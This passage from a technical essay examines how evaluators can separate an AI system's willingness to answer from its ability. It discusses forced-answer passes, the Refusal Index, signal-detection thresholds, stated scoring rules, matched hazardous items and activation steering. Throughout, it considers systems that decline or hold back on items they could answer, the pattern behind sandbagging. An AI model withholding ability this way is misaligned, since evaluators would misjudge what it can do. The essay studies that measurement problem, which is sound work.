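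They describe a person's goals by a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. A planner turns the reward function into a policy, the action the person actually takes in each situation:

planner(reward function) = policy

Observing a person reveals only their policy, meaning what they do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. They assume that the observer already knows the policy completely, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

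Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour. The person may have no goals and act by fixed rules. They may be perfectly rational, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else. Or they may have the opposite reward function and always choose the worst action by that standard. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can turn the person's policy into any of these three explanations, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible in any reasonable programming language.

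Simplicity also cannot distinguish the true goals from their opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would select against it. They support this with an informal argument that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for reading goals from behaviour.

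Separating willingness from ability in benchmark results is like separating an agent's goal from its planner. In both problems, two unobserved causes produce one observed behaviour, and the simplest explanation can be wrong. System C could have got 80 items right but got 56, and the simplest explanation is that it always tries and is no more able than System B.

The analogy fails in other respects. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, behaviour rules out no goal, whereas a correct answer, lucky guesses aside, shows that the system was able to give it and so puts a lower bound on ability. The two problems also require different kinds of assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as approximately rational, which observation alone cannot supply. How many items System C would get right if it tried is a factual question, once "trying"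 is defined. An evaluator who changes a system's incentives must assume that the change does not affect ability, which is called the exclusion restriction. That assumption could be false, but it is a claim about how the system works, so other evidence can count for or against it.

### Whether the ambiguity matters

Every claim about a disposition goes beyond the observed cases, as a defender of latent-variable models could point out. People reasonably call an intact glass fragile without seeing it struck, so it would be wrong to demand certainty about declined items. But the belief about the glass rests on similar glasses that someone did strike, and usually their fragility did not influence whether they were struck. An abstaining system chooses which of its answers the evaluator sees. More observations of the same kind tend to expose a mistake in an ordinary generalisation, but more rows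 and columns of the same table still leave s anywhere between 0 and 1.

A stronger defence is that evidence from outside the table can support the assumptions. *Multiple imputation and full law identifiability* (Karvanen and Tikka, 2024) gives examples in which data are missing not at random but the full distribution of the variables can still be identified under certain independence assumptions. In one, the chance that a second variable is missing depends on the first, which may itself be missing. The true average of each variable was 0. Using only the complete cases gave 0.41 for each, but a formula based on the assumptions recovered 0. This does not contradict the equal-fit theorem, because the independence assumptions exclude the rival models. But the examples do not cover a system that abstains because its answer would be wrong, since in them no variable's own value affects whether it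 is missing.

Outside evidence is most convincing when it concerns the cause of the missing answers. If a separate filter blocks prompts about pathogens before the main network runs, the network's answer cannot have influenced the refusal. An analyst who knows this can reasonably treat refusals as missing at random within a topic, provided the filter lets some questions through and does not select them by difficulty. Similarly, a record of weak students being kept out would support George's account of the school test. Evidence that logistic curves fit fully willing systems is less useful, because it does not show how an unwilling system chooses which items to fail.

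Some uses of a model need only predictions. George and Frederick disagree about guessing, but their models give the same probability that a given student will answer a given item correctly, so a school that wants to forecast scores on that test can use either one. Similarly, if deployment resembles the test, an evaluator can forecast how often a system will succeed in deployment without separating w from a.

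The forecasts differ when the conditions change. Maris and Bechger note that if students could tick "don't know", Frederick's model could account naturally for the new responses, while George would struggle to explain both sets of data. For AI systems, the change might be a new prompt, further training or the removal of a filter. If the change made Systems B and C try on every item, only C's score would rise, but a model fitted only to their identical rows would forecast the same score for both.

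## Collecting data that tell the two quantities apart

An evaluator who can run a system again under different conditions can learn more than one table of results allows. Suppose System C, which got 56 of 100 items right, gets 70 right after the evaluator gives it a better reason to try. Let w₀ and w₁ be its willingness in the two runs, and suppose the change left a, its chance of success when it tries, as it was:

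p₀ = w₀ × a

p₁ = w₁ × a

Dividing the first equation by the second removes a:

p₀ / p₁ = w₀ / w₁

System C's willingness in the first run was therefore 0.56 / 0.70, or 80%, of its willingness in the second. The levels are still unknown because all three rows below fit both runs exactly.

| Willingness, first run | Willingness, second run | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
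| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The second run raises the lower bound on ability from 0.56 to 0.70, the higher of the two success rates. Further conditions would add ratios and might raise the bound again. To find the level of ability, a, the evaluator needs a condition in which the system is certain to try, because its success rate there equals a.

The derivation needs the exclusion restriction because it fails if the change also affects ability. Suppose the new prompt had instead added an instruction to reason step by step, and this raised a fully willing system's ability from 0.56 to 0.70. The same division would then give a 25% rise in willingness, even though willingness had not changed. A partial check is to make the same change on items that give the system no reason to hold back. If its success rate rises there too, the change probably affected ability.

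### The forced-answer pass

The most direct attempt to make a system try is a forced-answer pass, a second run in which the evaluator tells it to answer the items it declined. Pan and colleagues base their Refusal Index on this procedure. They first let the system decline questions, then rerun only the declined ones with a prompt that forbids declining and gives ten example questions with answers. If the system declines again, they count the response as wrong.

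Suppose System A gets 12 of its 30 declined items right when forced to answer. The two runs together give this table:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first run | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Declined in the first run | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

System A's success rate over all the items is now known to be 0.68, whereas the first run alone could only place it between 0.56 and 0.86. The system succeeded on 40% of the items it had declined and 80% of those it had answered, so it tended to decline the harder ones. The table can also be used to calculate δ, which in the Mislevy–Wu model measures how much more readily a system tries an item it would get right than one it would get wrong. The odds of success are 4 on the answered items and 0.67 on the declined ones, a ratio of 6, so if the items are otherwise alike, δ is ln 6, or about 1.8.

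The Refusal Index measures how closely a system's refusals follow its errors. It treats each item as having two hidden scores, one for how strongly the system tends to decline it and one for how strongly it tends to get it wrong. Both scores follow a standard bell curve, and their correlation is ρ. The system declines when the first score passes a threshold, and would answer wrongly when the second passes another. Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula. It links two quantities through a single correlation without assuming how either is distributed on its original scale. For System A, the calculation has three steps:

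1. The two rates fix the thresholds. Declining 30% of items puts the first at 0.52 standard deviations above the mean, and failing 32% puts the second at 0.47.
2. The software looks for the ρ that best fits the four cells. With ρ = 0, the system would both decline and fail 0.30 × 0.32, or 9.6%, of the items. The observed share is 18%, which requires a ρ of about 0.60.
3. A standard formula converts ρ to a rank correlation: (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) = 0.58.

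An index of 1 means the system is always more likely to decline the items it is more likely to get wrong, and an index of 0 means its refusals and errors are unrelated. System A's index is 0.58, so its refusals are related to its errors fairly well but far from perfectly.

The copula also predicts that if A became more cautious and declined 50 items, with the same ρ and underlying success rate, it would get about 43 of its 50 answers right, compared with 34 if it declined at random. A prompt that changes only caution should shift accuracy as the copula predicts and leave the index unchanged.

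### How stable the index is

Pan and colleagues tested 16 systems on five datasets: SimpleQA, questions generated from Wikipedia, and three sets in which the accompanying text was misleading, contradictory or missing the answer. They ran SimpleQA with four prompts of varying caution, which changed the other summary scores. These runs also test the index's stability. The table gives each score's coefficient of variation across the four prompts, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

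| Score | Average of five systems | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Correct given attempted | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| F-score | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Weighted score | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The index varied less on average than any other score, but not for every system. For one of the Qwen systems, correct given attempted varied less than the index (0.06 against 0.09). Gemma-3-12B's index varied far more than the other systems', and its published value of 0.25 lies outside the published 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so that estimate deserves little trust.

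An index that is stable for one system may still rank systems inconsistently. Across eight test settings, agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for the F-score, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pan and colleagues attribute the F-score's advantage to accuracy and refusal rates, which rank systems consistently by themselves. After they removed the effects of both, agreement was 0.49 for the index and at most 0.39 for the other scores.

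The index describes how well a model chooses what to decline, and does not measure its ability or willingness. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and declined 6%, with an index of 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9% correctly and declined 85%, but its index was 0.52 because its refusals followed its errors more closely. For System A, the estimate of ability is the 0.68 from the combined table, not the index.

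One pair of runs cannot test the choice of copula. Once the refusal and error rates are fixed, the table has only one free number, and any copula that can reproduce that number fits perfectly. Pan and colleagues report that the Gaussian copula fitted better on average than three alternatives, but it is more informative to test whether one curve predicts the results at several refusal rates. One curve roughly did so for most of the systems in the table.

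### Is a forced answer a best effort?

The figure of 0.68 measures System A's ability only if the system tried on all 30 forced items and the new prompt did not change its chance of success. As evidence for the second condition, Pan and colleagues compared questions that a system had answered under two prompts. The two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time.

This is limited support because it covers only questions the system answered under both prompts, and the doubt is about the ones it declined. Two runs can also agree often on a hard test because both get most questions wrong. Gemma-3-12B got only 6% of its attempted questions right, and two runs that each got 6% right independently would still agree 89% of the time.

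A forced answer is not always the answer the system held back, because answers can change between prompts. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) found that these changes can greatly affect the results. It compared how many correct answers open systems withheld with how many a separate confidence signal would have withheld at the same rate of declining. The systems withheld more, by 6.8 percentage points of the declined items. Two other ways of handling the changed answers gave differences of 1.3 and 14.8 points.

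Forced answers can underestimate ability if the system guesses carelessly or declines again, and overestimate it if some guesses are lucky. If System A's items had four options each, 12 right answers out of 30 could consist of 6 it knew and 6 lucky guesses among the other 24.

The procedure is least suited to refusals based on content. Pan and colleagues limit the index to factual questions and warn that it may not carry over to safety refusals. A system that refuses a question about pathogens may well refuse it again, and counting the second refusal as wrong again treats unwillingness as inability. System C never declines, so it has no items for the second run. If the evaluator repeated the whole test and told C to try, C could hold back again.

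Offering the option to abstain only in the second run can reduce one of these problems, because no system then has to reverse an earlier refusal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used this order, but its second prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A system could abstain because it believed the warning, even if it would otherwise have trusted its answer.

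### Sensitivity and the response threshold

An evaluator can also change what a system gains or loses by answering, instead of ordering it to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, predicts the effect. A person listening for a faint tone has a sensitivity, which is their capacity to tell tone from silence, and a threshold, which is how much evidence they need before saying they heard it. Paying them more for each correct detection should lower their threshold without increasing their sensitivity.

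The same split applies to refusals if unsafe requests are the signal and refusing is the response. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a system refuses and F the share of safe ones. With z converting a share into a position on the bell curve, sensitivity d′ and the threshold c, also called the criterion, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
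|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Stricter prompt | 93% | 41% | 1.70 | −0.62 |
| More discerning system | 93% | 20% | 2.32 | −0.32 |

The stricter prompt makes the system refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe, which lowers c and barely changes d′. The system in the last row refuses just as many unsafe requests, but mostly by telling them apart from safe ones.

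Sensitivity in this sense differs from ability (θ), because a system may be excellent at recognising dangerous chemistry questions but unable to answer any of them. For abstention, the signal is an item the system would get wrong, so computing d′ requires forced answers. System A declined 18 of the 32 items it would have got wrong and 12 of the 68 it would have got right, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of 0.39. These figures summarise the same table as the Refusal Index, and the same doubts about forced answers apply to them.

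Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether prompts move only the threshold. They gave 13 systems fixed sets of safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), each at three levels of clarity. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the threshold, c, that the other factors left unexplained, and for 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability, d′. All 13 systems had a lower refusal threshold when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering.

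Clearer prompts lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain. At those averages, a system's refusals would rise from 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from 5% to about 6% of safe ones. So for refusal, changing the prompt comes close to the ideal of changing only willingness.

The measurements warrant caution. About a third of the replies asked for clarification, and the analysis grouped these with full compliance as non-refusals. A human rater agreed with the AI judge's labels on only 72 of 105 replies. The three most advanced systems received at most 30 requests.

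Another weakness is that the formulas assume the evidence is equally spread out for safe and unsafe requests. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change d′. Suppose z(H) = 1 + 0.6 × z(F) for some system. Then d′ is 1.4 when the system refuses 16% of safe requests and 1.0 when it refuses half of them, even though its discernment hasn't changed.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used a system's confidence to separate its right answers to factual questions from its wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The study also shows how a plausible manipulation can break the exclusion restriction. Cacioli tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a system's text, acts like a change in payoffs. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the threshold, but it also changed the answers. One Llama system's accuracy fell from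 59% to 34%, while its measured sensitivity rose because confidence scores became more spread out. An evaluator who assumed that temperature changes only willingness would have misread the changes in threshold, accuracy and sensitivity.

### Stated scoring rules

An evaluator can change payoffs by announcing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

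If a system followed such rules, the evaluator could raise t in steps and measure the system's accuracy on the answers it drops at each step. Suppose System A answers 70 items and gets 56 right when t is 0.5, and answers 60 of the same items and gets 51 right when t is 0.75. It had answered five of the ten dropped items correctly, a success rate of 50%. At t = 0, abstaining earns nothing and the system should answer every item, so the forced-answer pass is the t = 0 case of the same experiment.

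*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested whether open systems follow the rule. It used 12 checkpoints, three training stages from each of four systems with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts stated only the rule, while others also told the system to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
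|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstention line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the abstention line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so if anything the systems abstained slightly less when the scoring favored abstaining more.

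Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. Without the line, the checkpoints abstained on an item at one threshold but answered it at a higher one for an average of 13.5% of items, and for 40% in the worst case. A system that follows the rule could not do this if its estimated chance of being right stayed the same across prompts.

The systems abstained on many items they could have answered correctly. They abstained on more than 90% of items at every threshold, which would be reasonable if they gave nearly every answer less than an even chance of being right. To estimate those chances, the study asked each system whether its own forced answer was correct and adjusted the resulting probabilities using graded answers. At t = 0.5, these estimates selected 46% of the items, and 71% of the forced answers on those items were right. With the abstention line, the systems answered only 7% of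 items.

In another test, the prompt stated the probability that the system's answer was right, so the system only had to compare that number with the threshold t. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the rule) to 1 (following it). The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but on real questions with the abstention line, raising the threshold changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

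These results cover open systems of up to 32 billion parameters. The four frontier systems that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by abstaining on everything. An evaluator therefore has to check that a stated payoff affects the system before drawing conclusions from it. If the system ignores the payoff, w₀ equals w₁, and the second run adds no information about willingness.

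The abstention line has the opposite problem. It changes willingness a great deal, but it also includes an instruction to reply with only an answer, which could lower ability by cutting out written reasoning. Its strong effect on willingness therefore doesn't show that it affects willingness alone.

### Matched items

Evaluators can also keep the instructions the same and change the item. They try to write two equally difficult versions, only one of which gives the system a reason to refuse. For example, they could replace the food dye in a dilution problem with a toxin.

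Comparing two versions of one item removes its difficulty from the calculation. In the 1PL, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) are θ − b. If the versions share the difficulty b, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the system's effective abilities on them, then:

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, use this to compare languages. They gave about 80 systems the same questions in English and in one of 13 other languages. On questions with no cultural content, effective ability averaged 0.79 lower in the other language, which they read as weaker command of that language. On questions about local culture, the gap varied. Effective ability in Chinese was 0.48 higher than in English on cultural questions and 0.44 lower on neutral ones. The difference between these gaps is an advantage of 0.92, which they attribute to easier access to local knowledge.

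This second subtraction, called a difference in differences, would also help with refusals. If rewording an item affects performance in general, the evaluator can measure that effect with neutral rewordings and subtract it. The method assumes that rewording affects both kinds of item equally and that the two versions are equally hard.

The log-odds comparison treats the change as a shift in ability, whereas a drop in willingness multiplies the success rate. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. If a hazardous wording halves the system's willingness, it also halves its success rate on both, to 45% and 10%. If the wording instead lowers effective ability by 1, it subtracts 1 from the log-odds of success on every item, and the rates fall to 77% and 8%. Matched items across a range of difficulties can therefore help tell the two apart, provided the wording reduces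 willingness equally on easy and hard items.

The hardest part is matching harmless tasks to dangerous ones. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring capabilities on harmless tasks that share the structure of dangerous ones, then extrapolating to the dangerous tasks. They call defining the shared features the main scientific challenge. A pair of tasks also stops matching if the developer has removed toxicology from the training data.

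*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds matched items for a simpler decision, whether to use a tool. Each set of four questions combines two tools with two situations. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. All four questions require the same knowledge of the tools, and the right answer depends on the state of the room.

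A written rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the room to normal. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to how often a system said "Yes" at each score. The slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the threshold. Across 44 open systems, sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral system had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first usually said "Yes" only to actions that helped a lot, while the second usually said "Yes" even to some that moved the room further from normal.

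The researchers reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, as in "Is using the tool a mistake?" This showed that four of 16 systems had looked reluctant because they strongly preferred the word "No", and that they had almost no reluctance to act. The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for this preference. On a refusal test that always uses the same answer format, such a preference could also look like reluctance. The threshold did not consistently predict how ready a system was to act on other benchmarks, so willingness measured on matched items may be specific to those items.

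### Repeated sampling

Many systems answer with some randomness, so an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the refusals. Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times and measured how well the refusal rates separated questions a system got right from those it got wrong. Across systems, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the Refusal Index, which needs at most two runs.

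Repeating items can also produce answers to ones the system usually declines, without instructing it to answer. If it answers an item 1% of the time, 100 tries have a 63% chance of yielding at least one answer. But the system may answer only on the tries when it happens to generate a better answer. Repetition also doesn't help with items it always declines.

### Further training and internal measurements

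These experiments all change what the system receives, whereas further training changes the system itself. If a little training on how to respond makes a system solve items it used to fail, it probably had the ability already, because the training was too slight to teach it. This inference becomes weaker the more the training resembles the test.

Dong and colleagues trained each of four systems to imitate a copy of itself that they had made readier to act. This moved the threshold without significantly changing sensitivity. Training the systems on the correct answers moved the threshold but also raised sensitivity, so the improved scores no longer measured what the original systems could do.

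Successive versions of commercial systems can also differ in both willingness and ability. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compared AI agents on tasks where they should act and tasks where they should hold back. A newer DeepSeek system acted more readily than its predecessor, with almost the same sensitivity (1.32 against 1.27). GPT-5.5 also acted more readily than GPT-5.4, but its sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78. A policy change between versions is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment unless the evaluator knows what else changed.

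Evaluators can check whether training a system to abstain also changed its ability by forcing it to answer before and after training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* trained a 7-billion-parameter system to abstain at stated thresholds, and its forced accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Willingness after training can still depend heavily on the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained system answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when asked to keep its reply to a few words.

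Internal measurements record the network's activity as it produces a response. They can provide evidence about items with no answer, and about why the system declined. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also altered that activity, a technique called activation steering. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers subtracted the average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the system's activity as it worked made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

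This is direct evidence that something inside the system that normally accompanies confidence affects its decision to answer, which supports treating those abstentions as missing not at random. But the researchers selected the 50 questions by comparing the system's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent the choice to abstain. They also steered only one system, on factual questions, and refusals based on a question's content could have a different internal cause.

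Steering is another way to change the conditions, and it can also have side effects that need checking. Dong and colleagues steered five systems towards acting. A Mistral system went from using a tool in 37% of cases to 55%, and its accuracy in deciding when to use one fell by 3 points. Such an experiment assumes that the altered activity governs the decision to try and that altering it leaves problem-solving intact. This assumption is easier to test for steering than for a prompt, because researchers know which part of the network they changed. But if steering degraded a system's reasoning, the system would look less able than it is.

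### Choosing a design

| Design | What it can add | Main assumption | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two test conditions | The ratio of willingness and a higher lower bound on ability | The change leaves ability alone | Scores also change on items the system has no reason to decline |
| Forced-answer pass | A success rate on declined items | The system makes its best effort when forced | Repeated refusals, careless guesses, or answers that change with the prompt |
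| Changed payoffs | A response threshold, separate from sensitivity | The system follows the payoff, and only its threshold moves | Abstention does not follow the payoff, or sensitivity changes too |
| Matched items | The effect of whatever invites refusal, with difficulty removed | The versions are equally hard and require the same knowledge | Fully willing systems find one version harder |
| Repeated sampling | The probability of declining each item, and some answers to items usually declined | Occasional answers are typical of what the system could do | Items the system never answers, or success rates that depend on how often it answers |
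| Further training | Evidence of an ability that the system did not show before | The training changes willingness without teaching the task | Similar gains in systems known to lack the ability |
| Internal measurements | Evidence about the cause of a refusal or failure | The measured activity has the same meaning on declined items | The measure fails on new topics, or steering disrupts ordinary answers |
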